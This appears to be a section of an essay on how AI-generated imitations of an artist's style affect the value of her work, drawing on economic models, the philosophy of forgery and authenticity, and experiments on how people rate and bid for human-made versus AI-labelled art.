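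The price of a single work sold to the highest bidder depends on even fewer people, because bidding stops near the second-highest bidder's limit. With 100 ordinary buyers and a free imitation at k = 0.8, the price falls from almost £100 to almost £20. If the two highest bidders are collectors with no use for an imitation, the price doesn't change, even if the other 98 buyers would accept one. Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, argued that even an accurate copy of a famous artist's painting may be too poor a substitute to affect the painting's price, and might raise it by advertising the artist's work. They added that the copy may still reduce the artist's income by taking sales from reproductions the artist could have sold. Imitations could similarly hurt the market for a digital artist's cheap prints without affecting the market for their numbered editions.

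### More pictures for more people

In the example, the number of people with a picture rises from 50 to 100 when free imitations become available. Economists call this market expansion, and it is the main reason the total benefit rises. The 50 newcomers found the original too expensive, and they pay the artist nothing.

An expanding market helps the artist only if it brings people to her own work. Belleflamme and Peitz describe models in which piracy does bring people to the work. In Takeyama's model, a work is worth more to each person when more people know it. Suppose a comic has 100 keen and 100 casual potential readers. It is worth £20 to a keen reader if all 200 read it and £10 if only the keen ones do, while a casual reader values it at 30% as much. Without copying, the artist does best by charging everyone £6, which brings in £1,200. If free copies appear that are a quarter as good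 as the original, the casual readers use them. Everyone then reads the comic, so a keen reader will pay £15 for the original, and the artist earns £1,500.

Imitations are less likely to help in this way because they spread only the artist's style, and many people who see them will not know whose style it is. A pirated comic spreads her own characters and story, which gives her readers something to talk about.

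Imitations can also shrink a market. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, describe a platform where buyers have to search through the pictures on offer. Cheap generated pictures attract buyers by adding variety, but if they are much worse than the rest, buyers tire of sorting through them and leave. Zhang and Zhang's model also includes the effect of clutter on buyers. Adding generated work keeps raising the total benefit if clutter bothers buyers only a little, but the benefit eventually falls if it bothers them a lot. The example of the 100 buyers assumes that finding a picture takes no effort, so its figures are on the optimistic side.

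### Buyers' gains and artists' losses

When free imitations arrive with k = 0.8, buyers gain £3,000 and the artist loses £2,000. The artist's entire loss is money saved by the 50 people who still buy from her, who now pay £10 instead of £50. The remaining £1,000 is new benefit to people who previously had no picture. Belleflamme and Peitz likewise report that in basic models of piracy, buyers gain more than the seller loses in the short run. Somebody who cares about the total could therefore welcome imitations, and one commenter on *Some Thoughts on AI Art* argues along these lines, pointing out that people who enjoy art vastly outnumber people who make it.

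If one accepts the assumptions, the buyers gain £3,000 in total, or £30 each, and the artist loses £2,000 of income, but these figures do not settle whether the change is good. The buyers could compensate the artist in full and still be £1,000 better off, but nobody makes them do so. Some people will not object, because they think an artist has no more right to protection from cheap pictures than a taxi driver has to protection from night buses. Others will object because they think the imitations exist only because of the artist's own work, whereas the taxi driver contributed nothing to the buses.

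The buyers' gain also depends on the imitations being free. In Luo and colleagues' model, a platform sets the prices of creators' and generated pictures, and it needs the creators to stay because its generator is trained on their work. If the platform pays creators nothing for training, it has to keep their pictures selling, or the weaker creator will leave and withdraw her pictures from the training data. If the law requires payment, the weaker creator will stay for the training money alone. The platform then raises the price of creators' pictures and steers buyers towards generated ones, for which it can charge as much as they are worth to the buyer. Both creators end up better off and the total benefit rises, but buyers are worse off and the weaker creator no longer sells any pictures. The result assumes that creators can withdraw their work from training, which Hollie Mengert could not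 do once a model trained on her illustrations was public. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that the public gains whatever artists lose.

### Whether new work still gets made

So far, this section has assumed that the picture already exists. Landes and Posner start with the decision to make it, and they argue that a creator makes a new work only if she expects to earn more than it costs to create. She must decide before she knows whether anyone will want it.

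Suppose the picture would take £1,000 worth of the artist's time. Without imitations, she expects to earn £2,500 from the picture, so she makes it, and the total benefit after her costs is £2,750. With free imitations at k = 0.8, she expects to earn £500, so she doesn't make it.

The public's loss if she does not make a new picture depends on whether generators need it to imitate the style. If they can already produce the style from her older work, the 100 buyers will use imitations worth a total of £4,000 to them. The new original would have added £750 to that total at a cost of £1,000, so by this reckoning its absence is no loss. But if the picture would have been the first in a new style, generators have nothing to imitate without it, and the buyers get nothing. If she had made it and generators had imitated it, the total benefit after her costs would have been £3,750, more than in a world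 without generators. She would have lost £500, though, and the buyers, who would have gained £4,250, had no way to cover her loss.

Researchers who model the whole economy disagree about how much generated work depends on new human work. According to *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), AI never lowers total benefit if the quality of its output holds up. But under strong "model collapse", in which AI output gets much worse as human work becomes scarcer, society can settle into a mixture of human and AI work for tasks worth doing by hand that leaves it worse off than it would be without AI. Image generators probably won't collapse that badly, because developers can keep the pictures they already have. A more likely loss is that fewer new styles appear.

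*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) summarises two other economic models of whether developers should have to pay for training data. Yang and Zhang find that free training can raise total benefit when there are plenty of human works to learn from, but can reduce it when new works are scarce. Gans finds that copyright protection helps when a small model learns from an identifiable set of works, but its effect is unclear for a large model trained on the whole web. By that distinction, the case for paying the artist is strongest when someone further trains a model on one person's pictures, as Kalu did with Mengert's.

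Direct evidence that artists are giving up is harder to find. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, 88% of the artists said that imitation by AI would discourage new students from studying art. These artists were already alarmed, and their forecast deserves less weight than enrolment figures would. Nineteenth-century publishing gives some reason for calm. Varian recounts that American publishers could legally reprint English books without permission. In 1843 Americans could buy *A Christmas Carol* for six cents while English readers paid the equivalent of $2.50, though the American edition was probably just a pamphlet. American publishers still paid some English authors for early copies, because being first to print was worth money, and some of those authors earned more from America than from England. Illustrators have less of a head start to sell, since a generator can pick up a style from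 a handful of pictures in minutes. But many people make art for reasons other than money, and generators can also lower artists' own costs.

Imitations also affect how an artist spends her effort. Suppose she could improve the original by a tenth, to £110t. Without imitations, this would earn her an extra £250. If imitations at k = 0.8 improve along with it, to £88t, she gains only £50, so she has much less reason to make the improvement. If imitations cannot reproduce the improvement, they stay at £80t and she gains the full £250. Zhang and Zhang's simulation has the same pattern, since the creators who competed on technique dropped out and those who moved towards meaning and intention survived. An artist who expects to be imitated therefore has good reason to put her effort into whatever a generator cannot copy.

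## What an imitation cannot supply: authorship, history and scarcity

A generator cannot copy the fact that a particular artist made a particular picture. In the authenticity premium example, every buyer paid £20 for that fact. Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone has a good reason to pay for it, but they mostly had paintings in mind. A painting is a single object with its own history and a digital picture is not, so an argument for valuing an original Vermeer may not apply to an illustration on Pixiv.

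### Is the preference for originals snobbery?

In 1937 *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for a fortune as a Vermeer. As Jarrett (2012) recounts in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, its value collapsed when people learned that Han van Meegeren had forged it, although the painting itself had not changed. Dutton writes in *Artistic Crimes* that such cases raise the awkward suspicion that the critics had never been praising the picture for what they could see in it.

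The philosopher Alfred Lessing more or less accepted the suspicion in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965). He held that forgery matters to historians, lawyers and owners but does not affect how good a picture is to look at, and that anyone who finds a picture less beautiful because it is forged is a snob. Gregory Currie gave the idea an exact form, which *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* calls the transferability thesis. Under this thesis, two pictures differ aesthetically only if somebody can perceive a difference between them. Currie set aside cases of deception.

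Currie's thesis fits digital pictures even better than paintings, since two copies of a file can match exactly. But an imitation is a new picture and nearly always looks different from anything the artist made. Under the thesis, viewers should judge it by its looks, and by that standard some imitations will be better than the artist's work.

Lessing did think that van Meegeren's picture lacked originality. Vermeer had worked out a way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren repeated it in the twentieth. For the same reason, Lessing thought that nobody can forge a performance. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Stage Fraud* (2010), he imagines an unknown dancer whom the audience of *Swan Lake* mistakes for Margot Fonteyn, and denies that her performance is a forgery. Her dancing is as good as it looks, whoever she is, whereas a forger takes credit for an idea that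 somebody else had first. Digital work can have this kind of originality too. Hollie Mengert developed her way of drawing before anybody trained a model on it, and that is true whichever copy of her files a person has.

Lessing was asking whether the preference for a genuine Vermeer is sound aesthetic judgement, so his charge of snobbery is also not a prediction about prices. The fate of *The Disciples at Emmaus* shows that buyers have this preference, and an artist can earn a living from it whether or not it is snobbish.

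### Learning to see a difference

Nelson Goodman, who separated the arts that people can forge from those they cannot, answered the charge. Suppose laboratory tests have shown a viewer which of two paintings is genuine and which is a forgery, but she cannot see any difference between them. Goodman argued that the knowledge already matters because it tells her there may be a difference she could learn to see, which changes how she looks at both pictures now. Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers were one of his examples. Experts who had accepted some of the forgeries judged later ones by a standard that included the earlier fakes. Once the experts removed all the forgeries from the list of Vermeers, the differences became easy to spot.

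The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that Goodman confuses the existence of some aesthetic difference between the pictures with its relevance to judging them. He may have shown the first, but not the second.

Goodman's argument does not apply to two copies of one digital file, because they have no differences that training could reveal, and on his account neither is a forgery. It does apply to an imitation set beside an artist's body of work. Someone who learned Mengert's style from Ogbogu Kalu's model would expect certain brush textures and colours, and might never notice the expressions that she considers the point of her pictures. If enough people mistake imitations for an artist's own pictures, they may come to think less of her pictures too, much as the forgeries distorted the experts' idea of Vermeer.

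### Aura

The German critic Walter Benjamin argued in "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" (1935) that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's presence in one place and time, and with it the object's history. He called this presence the work's aura and thought that reproduction wears it away. He did not wholly regret this loss, because reproduction also frees art from ritual and brings pictures to people wherever they are.

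It is hard to find any aura in a digital picture. Benjamin remarked that it makes no sense to ask which print from a photographic negative is the authentic one. *Art in an age of artificial intelligence* suggests that aura was already fading when painters put pictures in portable frames, since a fresco stays on the wall where the artist painted it. The article calls a photographic negative at least the "ghost of an original". A digital drawing does not have even that. If aura requires a unique object, the drawing never had any for imitations to take away.

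Leitch and Chen think generators are a more fundamental threat than the reproductions Benjamin wrote about, because they produce endless variations that appear authentic, whereas a reproduction copies a known work. They may well be right, but for a digital artist the threat has to be to something other than aura. Her picture has a history, including the sketches, the layered working file and the date she first posted it, but that history belongs to the work and so equally to every copy.

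### A work as an achievement

Dutton finds the value in what the artist did. He treats any work of art, even a still one such as a painting, as the end point of a performance. In his example, two people listen to a dazzling recording of Liszt's piano studies. One is thrilled until the other tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the feat of playing he admired never took place. On this view, nobody can fully understand a work without some idea of how it came about, and a forgery is wrong because someone has misrepresented the performance.

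This argument applies equally to digital pictures, because an achievement does not need a unique object. An illustrator who solves a difficult pose on a tablet has achieved as much as one who solves it on paper, and every copy of the file results from that one solution. An imitation results from a different performance, in which engineers built a model, somebody wrote a prompt, and the style came from the artist's earlier pictures. If the person who posts the imitation says how it was made, nobody has misrepresented anything, and the original is still as much of an achievement as before.

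Viewers may still come to admire the original less. Someone who liked an illustration mainly because it must have been hard to draw may like it less after watching a generator make something similar in seconds. Dutton could rightly answer that the drawing was no easier for the artist. But a picture's absolute value is its value to a particular person, and people can change their minds about what impresses them.

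### Copies, coincidences and the artist's hand

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested why people prefer originals in *Art and authenticity* (2012). They considered Dutton's explanation, that people value the creative act, and contagion, the belief that an object takes on something of a person who has touched it. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) gives the example of people who would refuse to wear a sweater that Hitler had touched. Ordinary objects also become more valuable if a well-liked celebrity has handled them.

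In one of the five experiments, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that the second artist had seen the first painting and copied it. Everyone read that there was only one of each painting. Jarrett reports that people told of a coincidence valued the paintings similarly, while people told of copying valued the second painting especially low and the first especially high.

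The two groups saw the same paintings and believed them equally rare, so this result is good evidence that people value the creative act. It also suggests that a known copy need not lower the value of the original and may raise it, perhaps because people take copying as a sign of merit, or because the first painting looks better next to an inferior rival. A generated imitation is closer to the copy than to the coincidence, because the model learned from the artist's pictures. However, the participants spent no money and considered only one copy by one person, while an artist may face thousands of imitations.

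In the final experiment, which was about contact, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor's process was hands-on than if it relied on machinery, but this mattered far less for the furniture. The effect was stronger when the sculptor had made only one copy. Newman adds that people still preferred contact when the total effort was the same, and that they valued an authorised reproduction by the artist's assistant well below one by the artist himself.

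*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) measured how much value a perfect duplicate loses. The researchers asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that copies any object exactly. Each person saw one object, with its market value, and its duplicate. They rated how much money each was worth, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

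| Object | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

American respondents valued the duplicate painting at about half as much as the original, and Indian respondents at about four-fifths. Only about 30 people from each country rated each object, but a second experiment with 609 people, which measured only monetary value, found the same pattern for the painting. The researchers attribute the gap between the countries to American culture's greater emphasis on the individual. If so, an artist who sells internationally may not get the same premium for authenticity in every country. The results for the bone and the rock show that people also value genuineness in objects that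 have no author.

These figures compare an original with its duplicate, but they do not show whether the duplicate's existence lowered the original's value, because everyone who rated the painting had heard about the machine.

### Which reasons apply to a file

Newman and Bloom's explanation based on the creative act carries over to digital work, but their explanation based on physical contact mostly does not. A file on a fan's phone has never been near the artist. By the logic of the bronze experiment, even drawing on a tablet may lower the work's value, since it puts a machine between the artist's hand and the work. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study in which 37 students read about an artwork that was destroyed after somebody had duplicated it. They were more inclined to treat the duplicate as a continuation of the original if the artist had made it than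 if somebody else had made it with his agreement. With a digital file, it is hard to see why it would matter who made the copy.

Digital work may keep a weaker form of contact with the artist. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* discusses "human marks", the small irregularities that show how a hand moved, and argues that viewers take them as signs of an author. Strokes drawn on a tablet have them too. Currie, at a seminar described on the website of the artists' organisation a-n, called contagion too illogical an explanation and said that people value the evidence of an artist's making and thinking in the work. If he is right, a digital picture loses little because the artist never touched it. But generators can reproduce brush textures, and probably irregular strokes, so the marks can protect an artist only if viewers know that a person made them. Artists can still offer physical contact by selling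 signed prints or preparatory sketches.

History also seems to matter less for useful things. Newman and Bloom predicted that the more functional value an object has, the less people care about who made it and how, and the furniture result fits their prediction. This is bad for illustrators, because commissions are the most functional thing they sell.

Artists who use generators to cut their own costs may also lose some of the connection. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people, in which people felt less authentic about creative work they had made with AI than about work they had made alone, and thought it contained less of their love. The study measured the makers' feelings, so it does not show that buyers would pay less.

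### A finite body of work

An original painting is also rare. *The Vanity of Small Differences* examines whether people prefer originals for their rarity or their history, which is hard to tell because a painting usually has both. Numbered editions separate the two. All the prints in an edition of 100 are equally rare, but according to research that Carson and colleagues review, people pay more for low-numbered prints, which seem closer to the moment of creation. History can therefore add value even when rarity is the same.

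Leitch and Chen argue that art has value because every artist dies, which limits how many works each can make. They say the art market enforces this limit through records. Major artists have a catalogue raisonné, an annotated list of all their known works, and each work has a record of who has owned it. Leitch and Chen expect generators to have no meaningful effect on the Impressionists, because no imitation can be added to those lists. They expect the harm to fall on living artists, who have distinctive styles worth imitating and are still trying to sell new work.

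That prediction is plausible, but an artist's limited output cannot by itself explain why her work is valuable. Childhood drawings are also limited in number, and hardly anyone wants to buy them. Rarity raises the price of something people already want, and if they only wanted the look, an imitation will satisfy them. Scarcity is also weaker for a digital artist than for a painter, because she can authorise a million copies of each picture she makes.

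### Snobs and bandwagons

The number of similar pictures can also affect buyers who would never accept an imitation. In "Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand" (1950), the economist Harvey Leibenstein described how demand for a good can depend on how many other people have it. In a snob effect, people want something less because others have it, and in a bandwagon effect they want it more.

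Suppose two fans would each pay £200 for an artist's print, and neither has any use for an imitation. Imitations then make no difference to either of them under the rule for the most a buyer will pay. But suppose the first fan likes having something unusual, so the print loses £10 of value for her with every thousand imitations in circulation. The second likes sharing other people's tastes, so it gains £5 for him. After 10,000 imitations, she will pay £100 and he will pay £250. This time the absolute value of the print has changed, and it would stay changed even if the buyers could no longer get an imitation.

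Leibenstein was writing about how many people own the same good, and buyers will differ over whether an imitation counts as the same good. A collector who is proud of owning number 3 of 50 will count only those 50 prints, while someone who bought a print so that her wall would look like no one else's will count every picture with that look, whether a person or a machine made it.

The Impressionists are an encouraging case for artists. According to Leitch and Chen, their paintings are among the most reproduced images in Western art and still reliably sell for millions. This fits a bandwagon effect, although fame could have caused both the reproductions and the prices. The case is also weaker evidence about imitations, because a poster of a Monet usually has Monet's name on it. An uncredited imitation may make an artist's look commonplace without making her any better known.

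A snob effect also makes it harder to respond to imitations by cutting prices. A lower price brings in new owners, which puts off buyers who want something few people have. Leibenstein's third effect, named after the economist Thorstein Veblen, applies to buyers who want a thing partly because it is expensive. A price cut makes the thing less attractive to them even if nobody else buys it.

### Can a token make a file scarce?

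Blockchain tokens are an attempt to give a digital file the scarcity of a canvas. Adler points out that the markets for tokens and art both depend on a stark division between original and copy. For a painting, that division comes from how the object was made, while for a token the issuer simply declares it. Strangers can still issue another token for the same picture, or for an imitation, so buyers need to know which tokens really come from the artist, just as they use a catalogue raisonné to check which paintings are by Renoir.

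Auction sales suggest that a token's value depends mostly on the artist, and that scarcity alone is not enough to make it valuable. In early 2025 Christie's held *Augmented Intelligence*, its first auction of AI art, in which most of the lots were tokens. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) gives the results. The auction raised $728,784, about a hundredth of what Beeple's *Everydays* had fetched four years earlier. A single work by Refik Anadol, a well-known media artist, accounted for $277,200 of it. Half of the 28 works that sold went for less than $10,400, and Christie's reported no bid for six others, one of which it had valued at $180,000 or more.

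The auction is an imperfect test because the artists had used AI, and a letter signed by about 6,500 people asking Christie's to cancel the sale may have put off some bidders. But Christie's did not rely on tokens to make the works seem valuable. It headed most lots with a human artist's name, and many came with a physical object, such as an oil painting, a woven tapestry or a print. Van Heerden thinks a blockchain record cannot give the same sense of heritage as an object people can hold.

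There was similar evidence in the 2026 market, where the token marketplace Nifty Gateway closed while the John Gerrard edition at Art Basel sold for half a million dollars. Buyers will evidently pay a great deal for a scarce digital work when they want that artist's work and trust the promise to limit it. A token can record that promise, but an artist can make it only about her own pictures, and the token does not limit how many other pictures look like hers.

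## How people value human-made pictures beside generated ones

Someone choosing between an artist's print and a generated picture may care about how each looks and who made it. Psychologists separate these two influences by showing people the same picture under different labels. If people value the picture more when they believe a person made it, that belief accounts for the difference.

Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar of Columbia Business School published six experiments of this kind in 2023, with 2,965 people in all. Most of the experiments used a set of 28 pictures. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and half were generated in the same artists' styles. In a trial run, 105 people guessed where each picture came from, and their guesses were much the same for both kinds.

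### One picture under two labels

In the first experiment, 119 Americans rated all 28 pictures on eight qualities, from 1 to 7. Each person saw 14 pictures labelled as human-made and 14 labelled as AI-made, with the labels assigned at random. The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points. It most lowered ratings of how expensive a picture seemed (0.45 points) and how skilfully it was painted (0.30 points). More than 70% of the participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

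The most quoted result is much larger. According to Columbia Business School, participants valued AI-labelled art 62% less than art labelled as human-made. In this experiment, the last one, 527 people chosen to represent the American population each saw a painting credited either to an invented artist, Jamie Kendricks, or to an AI program. They estimated what it was worth and how long it took to paint. The AI label cut the estimated painting time by 77%.

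The 62% does not predict what an imitation would sell for. Participants did not buy anything, and the researchers described the pictures as paintings on sale at a private gallery, so participants were not thinking about digital files. The label also described a program that worked entirely by itself, whereas someone has to ask for an imitation of a particular artist's style.

Other experiments have had similar results. In one, described in The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art*, 150 people rated 30 pictures from the AI art site Artbreeder. All the pictures were generated, but some were falsely labeled "human-created". *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews this research and reports that AI labels on paintings have lowered ratings of liking, beauty, profundity and worth. It lists similar effects for music, news headlines, and abstract paintings at an art fair,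 which suggests that the effect is not limited to online surveys.

Researchers disagree about who reacts most strongly to an AI label. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024), an article about copyright, summarises four studies with 1,708 people, in which the label lowered opinions of the pictures most among those who believed only humans can be creative. The Columbia researchers found the bias whatever people thought of AI, although anxious participants gave AI-labelled pictures lower ratings overall.

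In six studies reported in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found that people judged a work more authentic when it seemed to reveal its maker's experience, feelings and intentions. On this account, a replica can feel authentic because it still seems to reveal the artist's mind, while AI art feels inauthentic even when it is technically impressive.

### What changes when people see both

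The Columbia researchers also tested whether an AI-labelled picture affects how people judge a human-made picture shown with it. They showed 405 people two paintings, one after the other. Some participants read that people had made both, and others read that an AI program had made the first and a person the second. The second painting and its label were identical for these two groups, but people rated the painting higher if they had just seen an AI-labelled one. They found the same gain in creativity ratings in a second experiment with 789 people and in a third with about 700, who saw pictures chosen at random from the full set.

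This contrast effect resembles Newman and Bloom's finding that people valued a painting more highly when they knew somebody had copied it. But the human-labelled painting was rated higher only when it followed an AI-labelled one, not when it followed another human-labelled one. The business school's summary describes this as a gain in value, but the researchers found it mainly in ratings of creativity and appeal, and people can find a picture more creative without paying more for it.

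Comparison with human-made pictures also accounts for part of the bias against AI-labelled ones. In another of the Columbia experiments, 415 people saw 28 pictures that either all had an AI label, all had no label, or came with a warning that some were AI-made. Nobody could compare a picture labelled as human-made with one labelled as AI-made. The AI label no longer made much difference to how colourful or complex the pictures seemed, but people still judged AI-labelled pictures less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones. In a different experiment, with 952 people, ratings of AI-generated and human-made art differed only when people saw the two together.

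*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports conflicting results from 250 people who used a rating scale and 102 who had to choose between two pictures. It concludes that people do prefer human art and that ratings of single pictures are not sensitive enough to detect the preference reliably. But the comparison itself may create the preference, by making people think about authorship when they otherwise wouldn't. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The difference matters to an artist because a customer may choose a print from a page that also shows generated pictures, then hang it on a wall where there are none.

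If comparison creates the preference, imitations could raise an original's standing while people are looking at both, without changing its absolute value. Even when its standing rises, its price may not. Suppose a fan would pay £60 for an artist's print, could have a free imitation worth £48 to her, and has room for only one picture. She will pay at most £12 for the print. If an AI label cuts the imitation's worth to her by the full 62%, to about £18, and seeing the two together raises the print's worth by a tenth, to £66, she will pay up to about £48. That is four times as much, but still less than the £60 she would have paid without the imitation.

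The artist benefits only if seeing the imitation beside the original raises the original's value to a buyer by more than the imitation itself is worth to that buyer, net of its cost. Any increase is enough when the buyer has no use for generated pictures, because the imitation is worth nothing to her, but the condition is very hard to meet when the buyer would happily take the imitation.

Horton's advice to artists makes most sense for the first kind of buyer. He suggests that an artist at an art fair should remind visitors that much of the art on the online marketplace Etsy comes from algorithms, while her own work is made by hand. This works only if visitors believe her and see the generated pictures as inferior. The experiments tested the second condition with a couple of pictures seen within minutes of each other. But if an artist's followers see hundreds of generated pictures in her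 style every month, snob effects could outweigh any gain from the contrast.

Artists who use generators themselves may benefit too. In the experiment with 527 people, everyone then valued a second painting, made by an artist working with an AI program. On average, they valued it between the human-made and AI-made paintings. They credited the artist with 54% of the work if they had just seen an AI-labelled painting, but only 37% if they had just seen one by a person.

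### What people say they would pay and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people, most of them students, about how much they value visible human effort. Asked whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, 72.9% said yes. The paper treats this as evidence of a significant economic premium, but 51 people saying yes is far too little to support that. Respondents did not have to spend any money, and the question did not specify how much more they would pay or for what. The researchers had also shown them examples of artists' effort before asking, which probably made them more likely to say yes. The survey is more useful on how artists can make their effort visible, since respondents picked videos of the artist at work more often than any other sign of effort.

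The economists Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment in which students at Newcastle University would bid real money for small art prints. Under the analysis plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), students bid in groups of four on ten prints in turn, using an allowance from the researchers. One of the ten auctions, picked at random afterwards, counts for real. The highest bidder wins the print but pays only the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what the print is worth to them. A student who values a print at £4 but bids £3 pays no less if she wins, and she may lose a print she could have had for £3.50.

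To choose the prints, the researchers asked people online to guess whether each of about 200 pictures was human-made or generated, and dropped those that people could identify. They then matched the remaining human-made and generated pictures on how much people said they would pay for them. They planned to have 240 students take part in four equal groups. Two groups bid on human-made prints and two on generated ones, and only one group in each pair knew where its prints came from.

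"No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production" (Lane and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable premium for human authorship in what students would pay for a small print, but the experiment could only have detected a fairly large one. According to *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a follow-up, the bids of the two informed groups had a standard deviation of £2.33. With about 60 students in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about £1.20 a print but could easily have missed one of 50p. Each student also saw only one kind of print, and the bias against AI-labelled art is weakest when people have nothing to compare it with.

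Heinrich et al. (2026) registered a larger follow-up, *Valuing AI Art*, in June 2026, with a target of 1,068 members of the British public. Each person had £12 to bid on either art prints or mugs printed with haiku, and knew whether a person or an AI had made the pictures or poems. With 252 people in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of about 58p. They predicted lower bids for AI work in both cases, despite their earlier result. In July, *A Silver Lining?* (TUHH, 2026), a notice from Hamburg University of Technology, announced a new working paper on human-made and AI-generated production "in two domains". The title rephrases the earlier verdict as a question, which hints at a less clear-cut answer, though a title is weak evidence.

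The most direct comparison of ratings with payment uses prose. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had the language model GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They gave the story and a short biography of Brown to 654 people. Half believed Brown had written the story, and half learned that ChatGPT had.

The researchers interrupted the story halfway and asked participants what they would give to read the ending. They could offer part of a fifty-cent bonus and up to six minutes of dull typing. A randomly drawn price then decided whether they got the ending, so nobody could gain by understating what it was worth to them. Afterwards they rated the writing.

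Readers who believed the story was by ChatGPT rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest gaps for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the two groups made almost the same offers, which averaged about 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in work. Of all participants, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. This group rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but offered as much for its ending as for the ending of a story by Brown.

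Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay. Their result is good evidence against a large premium for human work, but weaker evidence that lower ratings don't reduce what people pay. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, the lower ratings for the AI-labelled story should have reduced offers by only about 1.3 cents. The reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the study could have missed a loss of that size.

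The setting may also have hidden a premium for human work, because somebody halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading, and that people may pay extra for human work in public to show what they value. Pictures have no ending to withhold, and those on a wall or a profile page are more public than a story read alone.

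Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, found an even looser link between ratings and payment. He asked 117 people to rate text from four unnamed language models and to bid for access to the models. Participants had consistent preferences about style, but those who rated a text as more attractive did not bid significantly more. All the text was generated, so the experiment did not test whether people pay a premium for human work. It does suggest that researchers should be cautious about converting ratings into money.

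Makers also thought that using AI reduced the love in their work more than its price. In one of the experiments by Carson and colleagues on how it feels to create with AI, 250 British adults rated a creative work they had made with AI and one they had made alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. With AI help, ratings for how much of the maker's love the work contained fell from 5.60 to 3.92, ratings of quality from 5.38 to 4.92, and ratings of how valuable or expensive it was from 3.19 to 2.83. The makers may be wrong about buyers, but their price ratings are in line with the auction results.

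People buying a cheap item in private will probably pay little extra because an unfamiliar person made it, even if they rate it a good deal higher. These experiments don't show whether the same is true of collectors, because none involved a purchase of more than a few pounds, a buyer who might resell, or a picture by an artist the buyer already admired.

### An artist's originals beside imitations of her work

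Nearly all of this research compares human work with AI work in general. An artist whose style people imitate needs to know how people value her own pictures beside generated ones that look like hers, and the general results could overstate or understate that difference.

The general results may understate how much an artist's authorship is worth. The Columbia experiments credited the human-made paintings to invented people, and a buyer has no particular reason to care that Jamie Kendricks painted something. A subscriber who has followed an illustrator for five years might care a great deal. The results may also overstate how much buyers would mark down an imitation. Dillion and colleagues describe AI art as inauthentic because no mind shows through it, but an imitation derives from one person's pictures, and a fan may feel that it carries something of the artist.

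Several experiments come close to the narrower comparison. The Columbia pictures included generated works in the styles of real artists, but the labels were random and did not name those artists. Some of the generated prints in the Newcastle auctions used a real artwork as a style reference, but the students who bid on them did not bid on any human-made prints. Abel and Johnson imitated a living author by name but showed readers none of his own writing.

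The closest experiment with pictures comes from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, whose *X Intelligence Issue 9* (2025) describes it. Three hobby artists made 60 drawings in total: black-and-white logos, charcoal animals and watercolour landscapes of the Pyrenees. A program turned each drawing into a short text description, and the image generator Stable Diffusion made a new picture from it. The researchers then asked 155 people to judge the drawings and their generated counterparts without telling them which was which.

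Participants rated each picture's creativity from 0 to 10 and then bid on the pictures in auctions. According to *The Creativity of AI*, a summary of the same research, the generated landscapes received higher creativity ratings and higher bids than the hobbyists' landscapes. Visible errors in the generated pictures did not lower their ratings and may have raised them.

This shows that buyers who go by looks alone can value a generated counterpart more than the picture it came from. It is not a full test of imitation, because the generator worked from a text description and may have captured a drawing's subject but little of the artist's style. The artists were also amateurs with no following, and the pictures were unlabeled, so the study could not measure a premium for authenticity.

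No published experiment seems to have offered buyers an artist's originals beside labelled imitations and made them pay for what they chose. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit a dozen working illustrators who agree to let them train a style-imitating model on their pictures. Bidders would look through twenty other pictures, then bid for one of the illustrators' prints under the same second-price rule as in Newcastle. All the pictures would be labelled accurately.

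| Group | Pictures seen before bidding | What a losing bidder takes home |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-made pictures by other artists | Nothing |
| Exposure | Imitations of the illustrator | Nothing |
| Substitute | Imitations of the illustrator | An imitation |
| Other style | Generated pictures in another style | A generated picture in that style |

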